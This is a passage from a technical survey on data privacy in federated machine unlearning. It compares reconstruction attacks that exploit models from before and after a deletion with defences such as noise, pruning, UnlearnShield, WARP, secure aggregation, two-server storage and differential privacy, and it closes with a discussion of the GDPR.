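A defence against these attacks must withhold information from the server, but the server needs most of what it receives to train the model. Noise and pruning make each client's update less exact, which usually lowers the model's accuracy somewhat. Two newer methods, UnlearnShield and WARP, disguise the change between the old and new models. Secure aggregation keeps the updates exact but lets the server see only their sum.

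### Noise and pruning

Before sending an update, a client can prune it by setting its smallest entries to zero, or add random noise to every entry. Zhou and Zhu tested both defences against FUIA on CIFAR-10. The reconstructions became blurrier as clients pruned more, and FUIA recovered nothing important once they pruned more than 20% of the entries. Noise with a standard deviation above 0.003 removed most features of the deleted images from the reconstructions. Zhou and Zhu recommend settings of exactly 20% and 0.003, although the protection they report is for values above these.

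Both defences made the model less accurate, but the paper gives two sets of figures that disagree.

| Defence | Setting | Accuracy in the results table | Accuracy in the running text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.1% | |
| Pruning | 10% | 78.3% | 76% |
| Pruning | 20% | 72.3% | 70% |
| Pruning | 30% | 67.8% | 62% |
| Pruning | 40% | 62.2% | 53% |
| Noise | 0.001 | 80.6% | 80% |
| Noise | 0.003 | 76.4% | 71% |
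| Noise | 0.005 | 72.3% | 64% |
| Noise | 0.009 | 65.3% | 54% |

Pruning reduces the model's accuracy surprisingly sharply on either set of figures. If the entries of an update follow a bell curve, the smallest fifth account for only about 0.4% of its squared length, so removing them barely changes the update. For sample unlearning, Zhou and Zhu had also pretrained the model on most of CIFAR-10, so it should have been fairly accurate even without the clients' updates. The paper does not explain the loss of accuracy. The effect on the attack is easier to understand, because FUIA subtracts one large sum of updates from another, and small errors in each can overwhelm the difference.

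Lamri and colleagues tested noise and pruning against DRAUN on CIFAR-10, using Alam and colleagues' unlearning rule. To prune, they removed every entry below a fixed threshold rather than a fixed share of the entries. The reconstructions got much worse as the threshold or the noise level rose from 0.00001 to 0.001. They report that strong noise or pruning lowers the model's accuracy.

The results for IGF were very different when Zhang and colleagues applied five common defences to the gradient differences that clients send as proof of deletion. The first row of the table gives the undefended result for ConvNet on CIFAR-10, which seems to be the closest comparison.

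| Defence | MSE | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0211 | 17.2 | 0.326 |
| Pruning, 90% | 0.0222 | 17.1 | 0.381 |
| Sign compression | 0.0225 | 17.0 | 0.380 |
| Gradient smoothing | 0.0232 | 16.8 | 0.385 |
| Gradient perturbation, 0.01 | 0.0197 | 17.6 | 0.366 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 0.0298 | 15.7 | 0.401 |

Only Gaussian noise raised the pixel error by much. (The running text gives its MSE as 0.0225, but that is the table's figure for sign compression.) The error was slightly lower under gradient perturbation than without a defence, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. These defences don't reduce the model's accuracy, because the proof never enters the model, but they can make the audit unreliable. Noise of 0.1 on each of 269,722 entries forms a vector of length about 52, so the auditor, who has to check the proof's length, could end up measuring mostly noise.

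### Why one attack survives what stops another

IGF resists noise partly because the auditor compresses each proof before inverting it. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions, so keeping only 433 of them reduces the noise's length from about 52 to about 2 while preserving most of the signal. Pruning nine tenths of the 269,722 entries still leaves about 27,000 numbers, far more than the 3,072 in a small colour image. Keeping only the signs of the entries also preserves much of the vector's direction, with a cosine similarity to the original of about 0.8 if the entries follow a bell curve.

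The amount of noise needed also depends on how many updates the server can combine. If a client adds fresh noise in each round and the server sums nine rounds, a contribution that repeats in every round grows ninefold, but the noise grows only threefold. A noise level that defeats DRAUN, which uses one update, may therefore be too low to stop an attack that uses many.

Attackers can also adapt to defences, as Wu and colleagues did by training their network on defended gradients. FUIA uses the older search method of Geiping and colleagues, so a defence that stops FUIA may not stop an attack with a stronger search.

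### UnlearnShield

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearnShield*, argue that common defences mainly change the size of a gradient's entries, while the attacks match its direction. Their defence changes the direction. They consider a central model owner who publishes a model before and after a deletion, and an attacker who inverts the difference, as in Hu and colleagues' attack. The owner protects the second model in four steps:

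1. The owner computes Δ, the change in parameters caused by unlearning.
2. The owner draws a random vector δ with one number per parameter. Its standard deviation is the average absolute entry of Δ.
3. The owner adjusts δ for ten small steps to reduce the loss below.
4. The owner adds δ to the unlearned model and publishes the result.

loss = 1 + cos(Δ, Δ + δ) + λ₁‖δ‖² + λ₂‖f(x) − f′(x)‖

The cosine term makes the published change differ in direction from the real one. The next term keeps δ small to protect accuracy. In the last term, f(x) and f′(x) are the outputs for the deleted image x before and after the owner adds δ. Keeping them similar should stop the model from relearning the image. Both λ₁ and λ₂ were 0.5.

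The team deleted one image at a time from a ResNet18 and averaged the results over 100 images. The table shows CIFAR-10.

| Defence | SSIM of reconstruction | LPIPS of reconstruction | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.753 | 0.014 | 86.7% |
| Pruning, 90% | 0.561 | 0.037 | 86.2% |
| Noise, 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.099 | 10.0% |
| UnlearnShield | 0.288 | 0.218 | 86.2% |

Pruning 90% of the entries lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point here, compared with about 12 points for pruning 20% in Zhou and Zhu's test. One difference is that Zhou and Zhu's clients pruned in every round, while a central owner can prune the change once. Noise of 0.1 reduced accuracy to chance level for ten classes, yet the attack still worked better than it did against UnlearnShield.

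On STL-10, UnlearnShield lowered SSIM from 0.726 to 0.328 and reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 points. It took about 0.4 seconds per deletion. When Xue and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence and matched the altered change, SSIM on CIFAR-10 rose only to 0.307.

The two similarity scores support different conclusions about how much protection this gives. An SSIM of 0.288 suggests a poor reconstruction, but an LPIPS of 0.218 suggests a closer match to the original than the recognisable DRAUN images in the first section, which scored 0.32. However, the two papers may not have computed LPIPS with the same network.

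Minimising the cosine term can also leave the image exposed, because the term is lowest when the published change points exactly opposite to the real one, and an attacker could undo that by flipping the sign. To hide the image, the published change should be unrelated to the deleted gradient. Once δ has a random part, the owner can also lower the cosine by shrinking the real change, which moves the model back towards the version trained on the image. The last term of the loss limits this, and a membership inference test gave almost the same result with and without the defence. But the test examines only the model's predictions, so it could miss information about the image that remains in the parameters.

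Xue and colleagues report only centralised results for UnlearnShield. The defence does not protect anyone from the party that runs it, because a curious federated server would already have the unprotected update before adding δ. The server would also need the deleted image to compute the last term. A client has both the image and its own update, so it could run the defence before sending anything, but Xue and colleagues do not test this.

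### WARP

*WARP*, published in December 2025, uses the fact that different parameters can produce the same predictions. Consider a neuron that multiplies two inputs by its incoming weights, adds the results, replaces a negative total with zero, and multiplies by an outgoing weight. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged. Suppose the owner takes one step of gradient ascent to unlearn the input (1, 1), then rescales the neuron in this way:

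| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 4) | 3 |
| After unlearning | (2.1, 4.1) | 3.2 |
| After rescaling | (4.2, 8.2) | 1.6 |

Without rescaling, the incoming weights change by (0.1, 0.1), which reveals that the two deleted inputs were equal. With rescaling, they change by (2.2, 4.2), and the equality is no longer visible. *WARP* calls this kind of rescaling teleportation because the parameters jump to a distant point while the predictions stay the same.

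One version of WARP rescales neurons by random factors, as in this example. The other adds steps between the ordinary unlearning steps:

1. The owner collects the inputs that each layer receives when the model processes retained images, and finds the main directions in which they vary.
2. The owner computes a step that makes the deleted images' gradients smaller and moves the parameters further from the original model.
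3. The owner removes the part of the step that acts on the main directions of the retained inputs. The layer's outputs for retained images then barely change.
4. If the loss on the retained images still rises too much, the owner cancels the step.

This version addresses two causes of leakage the team identified. Deleted examples with larger gradients were easier to detect, and approximate unlearning usually leaves the new model close to the old one, so the deleted data accounts for much of the difference between them.

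#### The attack that filters out retained data

The team tested WARP against its own attack, which filters the retained data's directions out of the update before inverting it. The attacker has both models and 100 training images. The attacker computes these images' gradients at each model and keeps the directions that explain 90% of their variation. Let Π_old and Π_new be the operations that keep only the part of a vector along the old and new models' directions. The filtered gradient is

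g̃ = Π_old (I − Π_new)(−Δ/η)

The operation I − Π_new removes directions that are still active after unlearning, which should belong mostly to the retained data. Π_old then keeps only the directions that were active before unlearning. The attacker then uses an image generator and the correct label to search for an image whose gradient matches g̃.

On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-18, rescaling reduced the average PSNR from 10.7 to 7.4 decibels and raised LPIPS from 0.56 to 0.68. The drop in PSNR is 31% of the original score. The paper gives about 45% because it divides the drop by the lower, defended score. Percentages of decibels mean little, though, and a clearer measure is the mean squared error, which roughly doubled from 0.10 to 0.21.

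Even without WARP, the attack was weak. It scored about the same as a plain picture in ImageNet's average colour would, roughly 11 decibels. The test therefore shows that WARP makes a poor reconstruction worse, but not what it would do to a good one, such as the near-copies in the UnlearnShield experiments.

WARP had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points for five of six unlearning methods. For the sixth, which was also used in the reconstruction test, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 79.7%. The version with extra steps increased running time by 27% on average. In a membership inference test at 79.7% accuracy, WARP held the attack's AUC to 0.516, close to random guessing. Adding noise instead left the AUC at 0.650 for the same accuracy, and noise strong enough to lower the AUC to 0.523 reduced accuracy to 68.2%.

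#### Undoing the rescaling

An attacker who knows about the rescaling could try to reverse it. The team tested an attacker who searched for the image and the rescaling factors together. This attacker did better than the ordinary one when the factors varied little, but the advantage disappeared as their spread grew towards 0.8, the value in the main reconstruction test.

A simpler attack, which estimates the rescaling factor and reverses it, might do better. In the example, the factor that brings the rescaled neuron closest to its original weights is 1.999. Reversing it gives changes of about (0.10, 0.10) in the incoming weights and 0.20 in the outgoing weight, almost exactly the real update. This works because rescaling a neuron does not change the loss, so a gradient has no component in that direction, and undoing the rescaling removes almost none of the signal. A real network has thousands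 of connected factors, but most neurons also have many weights from which to estimate them. The paper does not report an attack that estimates the factors before reconstructing the image. The version with extra steps should be harder to reverse, because its changes do not follow such a simple rule.

WARP was tested only in centralised settings, and its rescaling version would cause problems in FedAvg, where the server would average the rescaled neuron with another client's copy that still has the original weights. For the input (1, 1), the original neuron gives 18 and the unlearned one gives 19.84, with or without rescaling. The averaged neuron has incoming weights of (3.1, 6.1) and an outgoing weight of 2.3, so it gives 21.16, which is higher than either model's output. The method would fit better where the server passes on one client's unlearned model without averaging, as in the scheme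 by Halimi and colleagues.

### Hiding updates inside a sum

In the masking version of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. In the example below, clients A and B share the number 40, A and C share 15, and B and C share 62. All arithmetic wraps around at 100.

| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
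|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40 +15 | 60 |
| B | 7 | −40 +62 | 29 |
| C | 1 | −15 −62 | 24 |

The messages add up to 113, which wraps around to 13, the true sum of the updates. If the clients draw the masks uniformly from all 100 values, each message on its own is equally likely to be any of those values, so it reveals nothing about the client's update. Real systems use a separate mask for every entry in an update and wrap around at a much larger number. Unlike noise, the masks cancel exactly, so they reduce accuracy only through rounding.

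Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that DRAGD, DRAUN and FUIA's image attacks rely on. It does not affect attacks that use only global models, including FUIA's search for deleted classes and the attacks by Sheng and colleagues and by Quan and Montana. It does not stop IGF either, because the auditor receives the proofs separately.

Secure aggregation also fails when a client sends an unlearning update and no other client contributes one, because the sum is then that client's update. Requiring a minimum number of clients does not help if the others have nothing to contribute and send zeros. The method by Halimi and colleagues has this problem because the departing client unlearns alone. The client would be safer if it sent its unlearning update in a round when many others were sending ordinary training updates.

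Two consecutive sums can also expose a client. Suppose client A leaves and the server asks B and C to send their updates again. The new sum is 8, and subtracting it from the earlier sum, 13, gives A's update, 5. This is exact only if B and C send the same updates both times, as they might in the first round of exact retraining. In later rounds the model has changed, so the result contains an error that comes from every remaining client's data. In a federation of 100 equally large clients, about 100 times as many retained examples contribute to this error as when the server sees one client's updates separately. The error offers real protection, but it depends on how far the model has moved rather than on the cryptography.

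### Splitting the records between two servers

Masking also creates a problem for unlearning methods such as FedEraser and FedRecover, which need each client's old updates. Starfish, the system presented in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024), keeps these updates but divides them between two servers. A client splits each number v into a random number v₁ and the remainder v − v₁, and sends one part to each server. Neither part alone reveals anything about v. The servers can still add, multiply and compare the hidden numbers by exchanging messages, a technique called two-party computation.

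When a client leaves, the servers work through four stages:

1. They measure how closely the departing client's update matched the change in the global model in each past round, and select the rounds with the closest match. The default is 60% of all rounds.
2. They discard that client's updates and estimate what the remaining clients would have sent from the corrected model.
3. At regular intervals, they check whether the estimates have become too large, and ask the affected clients for exact gradients.
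4. They use the results to build a new global model.

The protection fails if the two servers share their parts, because together they could read every stored update. Starfish tolerates one curious server working with any number of curious clients, provided all parties follow the protocol. The global models are public, so attacks that compare them still work. The servers also learn the sum of the remaining clients' estimated updates in each unlearning round, and can compare it with the sum from training. The estimates come from a different model, so the difference between the sums would usually be badly distorted, but the paper's privacy goal covers only individual gradients and doesn't rule out leakage from comparing the sums.

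In experiments with 20 clients and 40 training rounds, unlearning for a small MNIST digit classifier took about 5.2 hours of preparation and one hour of online computation over a fast local network. The servers exchanged about 3.5 terabytes during preparation and 66 gigabytes online. Over a slower network, preparation took 7.2 hours. This overhead seems high for such a small model, though Liu and colleagues call it reasonable. The unlearned models had error rates similar to FedRecover's, and attacks designed to detect traces of the departed client succeeded slightly more often than after full retraining.

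"Certified" in the title refers to a bound on the distance between the unlearned model and a retrained one:

2 √( ηᵤ · [1/μ + 1/(σ(μ − 2))] · [F(M₀) − F(M*)] · t )

Here ηᵤ is the unlearning rate, σ is the share of past rounds used, t is the number of the unlearning round, and F(M₀) and F(M*) are the losses of the initial and best possible models. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upward by at least μ in every direction, and the formula makes sense only if μ is greater than 2. The losses of neural networks, including those in the experiments, are not strongly convex. The bound also shrinks as the servers use more past rounds, whereas errors rose in the experiments. Even a perfect bound would not measure the risk of reconstruction, since Bertran and colleagues recovered deleted records from models that had been fully retrained.

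### Batching requests and erasing old updates

Starfish can remove several clients at once, so a federation could take the easy precaution of collecting deletion requests and processing them together. The difference between two sums would then contain several clients' data instead of one client's. FUIA and DRAUN both produced worse images when a client deleted more examples, so mixing requests should make reconstruction harder. The federation could not wait long, since European law normally allows one month. Batching would not help against IGF, where each deleted image has its own vector.

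Erasing stored updates would remove the "before" half of the comparison in DRAGD and FUIA. With a single server, clients have to trust that it has deleted its copies. Starfish splits the records between two servers, and only one has to delete its part because the other part is random on its own. However, the servers need the remaining clients' records to process the next request, so they can't erase those. Erasure also does nothing against DRAUN, which uses no old updates.

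## What unlearning promises and what it leaves exposed

A federation can meet the formal definition of unlearning without using any of these defences, because the definition concerns only the new model.

### A guarantee about one model

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, use a standard form of the guarantee. Training involves random choices, so each procedure has some probability of producing a model in any given set W. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every W,

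P(unlearned model is in W) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in W) + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome that has a 10% chance after retraining has at most an 11.1% chance after unlearning. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

The old model does not appear in this inequality. Full retraining satisfies it perfectly, yet Bertran and colleagues recovered deleted records by comparing regression models from before and after full retraining. Gao, Garg and colleagues show how this can happen in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, using the example of a model that reveals the sum of its training records. The sum before or after a deletion may reveal little about any one person on its own, but subtracting the new sum from the old one gives the deleted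 record exactly.

The same effect appeared in simple language models that store how often short runs of words occur. A trigram model, which stores runs of three words, combines the counts from all 42,068 training sentences. Deleting one sentence lowers the counts of its trigrams, and because neighbouring trigrams share two words, an attacker can chain them back into the sentence. Over 1,000 deletions, the attack recovered the full sentence in the right order 97.3% of the time. When the model stored runs of two words instead, the attack succeeded 62.0% of the time.

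*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that retraining is a standard for keeping a model up to date, and that privacy needs a separate guarantee covering every released version of the model.

Zheng and colleagues consider it normal for the company to discard the old model, which prevents attackers from comparing it with the new one. But *TRACE* describes companies that keep old versions for audits and rollbacks, and in federated learning any client could have kept a copy.

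### How much of the leak is new

When an attack recovers a deleted image, the server might have been able to reconstruct it from the original training updates alone, even without the deletion. New updates computed only on retained data can reveal more about the image, because the server can compare them with the old ones. If the client unlearns by gradient ascent or a similar method, it also sends a message computed from the deleted data.

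Liu and colleagues, who want unlearning to add as little leakage as possible, do not specify how to measure the addition. In information theory, the natural measure would be

I(Z; new messages | old messages)

which is the information that the new messages give about the deleted data Z to someone who already has the old ones. The condition on the old messages is essential. If the records are independent, the new sum in the example above contains no information about the deleted record on its own, but it reveals the record completely to someone who kept the old sum.

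An experiment can estimate how much unlearning adds to what an attacker can recover by running an equally strong attack twice, first on the old updates alone and then on everything the attacker has. Most of the federated attacks do not do this. DRAGD comes closest because its baseline inverts the old gradient alone, but a stronger attack on that gradient, such as FedLeak, might leave less for the second gradient to add. FUIA isolates the added recovery only when a whole client leaves, and in that case it was small. For deleted samples, FUIA's baseline compares the two global models instead of inverting the client's old updates. DRAUN and IGF also lack a baseline that uses only the old updates. Their results show what an attacker can recover after a deletion, but not how much of it the attacker could already recover before.

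Some centralised studies separate the two better. In one test, Gao, Garg and colleagues assume that the attacker knows a deleted record's features but not its target value, such as the price of a house. The attacker asks both models for a prediction, ŷ from the old one and ŷ′ from the new one, and guesses

ŷ + λ(ŷ − ŷ′)

The old model was trained on the true value, so its prediction is usually closer, and the attacker continues past it in the same direction. This reduced the error by 67% on house prices and 71% on diabetes records, compared with the better of the two models' predictions. These figures use the best single λ for each dataset, which a real attacker would have to estimate from similar data. In ordinary linear regression, the correct λ is exactly (1 − h)/h, where h measures how strongly a record's own target affects its prediction. An attacker who could estimate h for each record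 would reduce the error further.

#### Deleted text after exact retraining

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard* (also titled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*), made a similar comparison for language models. They fine-tuned each model on a set of texts, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without a tenth of them. The attacker knows the first half of each deleted text and generates the rest one token at a time, choosing the token with the highest score

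p_new · (p_old / p_new)^w

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two models give it. Suppose w is 2. A token whose probability fell from 0.2 to 0.1 scores 0.4, while one that stayed at 0.3 scores only 0.3. The old model alone would have chosen the second token, but the attack chooses the one that the deletion made less likely.

The table shows, for two standard benchmarks, how often the attack completed a deleted text exactly. One of them, TOFU, consists of questions and answers about invented authors.

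| Benchmark and model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

As the first column shows, an attacker learns almost nothing from the new model alone, which is close to what unlearning guarantees. Access to the second model more than doubled the attacker's success for Phi-1.5 on MUSE. For Llama2-7B on the same benchmark, most of the exposure existed without it. Wu, Pang and colleagues also found that comparing models helped the attacker less when they trained the old model for longer and it memorised more. Deletion therefore seems to add most to the exposure when the original leak was moderate.

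#### What the unlearning step adds

The attack in *TRACE* (October 2026) recovered 51.25% of the deleted texts exactly after negative preference optimisation, an approximate unlearning method that trains the model to avoid those texts, and 5% after exact retraining. The approximate method computes its update on the deleted texts, which seems to explain much of the difference, but probably not all of it. The attack also builds its word list from tokens whose stored vectors changed, and retraining is likely to change many more vectors than a targeted update does. An attack designed for retraining might recover more than 5%.

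The baseline in *TRACE* ranks sentences with the old model alone. It recovered 28.75% of the deleted texts in the test where the full attack recovered 95%. This gap probably understates what the second model contributes, because the baseline appears to use the same word list as the full attack, and that list comes from comparing the two models. *TRACE* also describes a federated version of the risk, in which the server publishes a new global model after a single client's unlearning update and any other client with both versions could try the attack. The experiments do not include this case.

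A certificate does not necessarily cover the unlearning step. In the method of Wu, Tao and colleagues, clients exchange models directly, without a central server. A client that deletes m of its n examples computes the correction

(1/(n − m)) · H⁻¹ · Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ, with j running over the deleted examples

where H is the average Hessian on its retained data. It adds Gaussian noise and sends the result to every other client. The noise on each parameter has standard deviation

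σ = (2ML²m² / (λ³n²)) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where M, L and λ are constants that describe the loss. The first factor bounds the distance between the corrected model and a retrained one. The noise is therefore large enough to make those two models hard to tell apart, but it does not have to hide the correction. As n grows, the correction shrinks roughly in proportion to m/n, while the noise shrinks in proportion to (m/n)².

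For example, suppose all three constants equal 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and the client deletes one of 1,000 examples. The correction can be up to 0.001 long. In a model with 100 parameters, the noise vector is about 0.0001 long, a tenth of that. Another client that could estimate H could multiply the message by H to approximate the gradient of the deleted example. The noise would hide the correction better in a larger model, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

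### A bound that covers both models

One response would be to require that nobody else can notice any effect of the deleted data, even in what they saw before the deletion. Cohen and colleagues point out that one such definition, deletion-as-compliance, rules out even a public bulletin board, because people may have read a message before its author removed it. Differential privacy instead allows some leakage and limits it from the start.

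Training is ε-differentially private if changing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose that the original training meets this condition, and that the participants then retrain without a record z, using fresh randomness. For any sets of models A and B,

P(old in A and new in B, given z) = P(old in A, given z) · P(new in B)

Replacing z with a different record z′ multiplies the first factor by at most e^ε. It does not change the second factor, because retraining never uses the record. The pair of models is therefore still ε-private for the content of the deleted record, even to someone who compares them.

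A client that adds noise to its gradients has to use a fresh random seed when it retrains. If it reuses the old seed, the noise in the two first-round gradient sums is identical. When the server subtracts one sum from the other, the noise cancels along with the retained data's contribution, leaving the exact gradient of the deleted data.

The bound also protects only the record's content, and the observer may still see that a deletion took place. Kaplan and colleagues count adding a record and deleting it as two operations. If both must be hidden, so that nobody can tell whether the person ever took part, the privacy loss can be up to 2ε. For sums, they show how to release a noisy total after every change while protecting the whole sequence. Over 1,024 releases, each total contains at most 11 noise terms, but each term has to be about 22 times larger than the noise needed for a single release.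 Their main constructions cover sums, histograms and clustering, which are much simpler than training a neural network.

Retraining weakens the privacy guarantee more for the people who stay. Both runs use their records, so adding the two privacy losses gives a bound of 2ε, which grows to (k + 1)ε after k deletions. The person who leaves first still has a bound of ε. Approximate unlearning also weakens the deleted record's protection if the unlearning step uses that record. The total bound is then ε + ε₂ if this step is ε₂-private, and there is no overall bound if the step has no privacy guarantee.

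#### From ε to the chance of reconstruction

Balle and colleagues turn ε into a limit on reconstruction. Let κ be the probability that the best guess comes close enough to the record without looking at the model. If the attacker sees the output of an ε-private procedure, the probability of success is at most

κ · e^ε

This holds even if the attacker knows every other training record. Under the conditions above, it also holds for a pair of models. If the chance of guessing an image closely enough is one in a billion, an attacker has at most a 0.002% chance of reconstructing it that closely at ε = 10. Labels are much harder to protect. For ten equally likely labels, a tighter formula that Balle and colleagues cite limits the attacker's chance of recovering the label to 23% at ε = 1 and 69% at ε = 3. A federation could make it very hard to reconstruct a patient's scan while leaving the diagnosis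 exposed.

The weak point of the calculation is κ. Balle and colleagues show that quite large values of ε are enough when the attacker knows very little about a high-dimensional record. But someone who already has other photographs of the same person can guess much better, which raises κ.

Gao, Garg and colleagues prove that differential privacy with strong enough parameters also prevents the attacks in their paper. They note that it usually makes models less accurate for the same amount of data, and that weaker guarantees might reduce accuracy less.

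#### Noise that protects against the server

Noise that the server adds to the updates protects clients only from people who see the published model. To protect themselves from the server, clients must add noise before sending anything. The total ε must cover every message that depends on the record. Twenty rounds at ε = 0.5 each add up to ε = 10 under the simplest accounting.

If 100 clients each add enough noise to hide a record on their own, the noise in the sum is ten times larger than if the server had added it once. Clients could reduce the total noise by each adding a small share and using secure aggregation.

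Noise that blurs reconstructions, like the noise in the earlier tests against FUIA and DRAUN, provides no such limit unless someone also bounds each record's influence and computes ε. *TRACE* tests a defence in which the developer adds a vector at each unlearning step, with a random direction and a length equal to a fixed fraction of the gradient's length. At the highest noise setting, the attack's average text overlap with the originals fell from 0.875 to 0.406, but the model also forgot less. This noise gives no differential privacy for a single step, because an observer with a candidate gradient can check whether the noisy gradient lies at exactly the right distance from it, and almost no wrong candidate would pass. The paper calls the defence heuristic.

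### Requests that depend on the model

The argument for the pair of models assumes that nobody chooses what to delete after looking at the old model. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, show that when people do, the new model can reveal a deleted record. Suppose the model is the sum of all records, and the database contains either −2, −1 and 2, which sum to −1, or −2, 1 and 2, which sum to 1. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion, and otherwise everyone with a positive record does. The new sums are 2 and −2 respectively, so the new model reveals whether the database contained −1 or 1, even though that record was deleted.

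Someone who knows this pattern can tell from the new sum alone whether the deleted record was −1 or 1, even though the retraining was perfect and they never saw the old model. In practice, a published attack on a model might lead many members of one group to request deletion, and the absence of their data from the next model could reveal something about the person whose data the attack exposed.

Chourasia and Shah prove that protecting deleted records against such patterns requires protecting the remaining records too. If the remaining records have a privacy bound of ε_dp, and deletion leaks at most ε_dd when requests are independent of the model, the bound for someone who has used p earlier releases to choose requests is

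ε_dd + p·ε_dp

They use Rényi differential privacy, a variant that measures the difference between outcomes by Rényi divergence. Their algorithm continues training the old model on the changed dataset, adding noise at every step. For convex losses, the number of steps needed to erase the old data grows only with the logarithm of ε_dp/ε_dd, so stronger erasure takes relatively few extra steps.

They also require that the algorithm keep no hidden records between requests. An unlearning method that stores partial results can leak a little about a deleted record in each new release and eventually reveal it completely, even if every release meets the usual guarantee. FedEraser's archive of old updates is the kind of stored state that makes this possible.

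Unlearning without stored training data is also difficult because different datasets can produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows this for algorithms that receive only the trained model and the examples to delete. For example, the datasets 1, 2, 3 and 0, 2, 3 both have the median 2. If the median of two values is taken to be the lower one, deleting the 3 changes the median to 1 in the first dataset and 0 in the second. The old median and the deleted value are not enough to determine which is correct. A model that supports deletion without stored data may therefore have to retain more information about its training data than an ordinary model does, which could expose more to an attacker.

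### What the law settles

Chourasia and Shah exclude attacks that compare the old and new models from their guarantee. They argue that the right to be forgotten does not cover these attacks, because they rely on information published before the deletion request. This is reasonable for a model that strangers have already downloaded, but less convincing for a federated server, which has kept unpublished client updates that it could still erase.

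Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay on certain grounds, for example when they withdraw consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. Exceptions include data needed for legal claims. The article does not mention models, gradients or retraining, so whether it covers a stored update depends on whether the update counts as personal data. The regulation defines personal data as information relating to an identifiable person, taking into account the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. An update from which the server can rebuild a recognisable face seems to meet this definition, but a sum of updates from thousands of clients may not.

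In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, states that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Authorities have to judge case by case whether the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. Reconstruction attacks are therefore relevant evidence, but the opinion does not establish that exact unlearning is legally sufficient or that every old model must be deleted. It also leaves open how to treat two models that are each safe to release alone but together reveal a record.

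The question is most pressing when a client deletes one photograph and stays in the federation. The operator of a server that uses FedEraser may want to keep this client's old updates to process the next deletion request, but the client computed those updates with the photograph still in its data. Neither Article 17 nor the opinion directly answers whether the operator must erase them.
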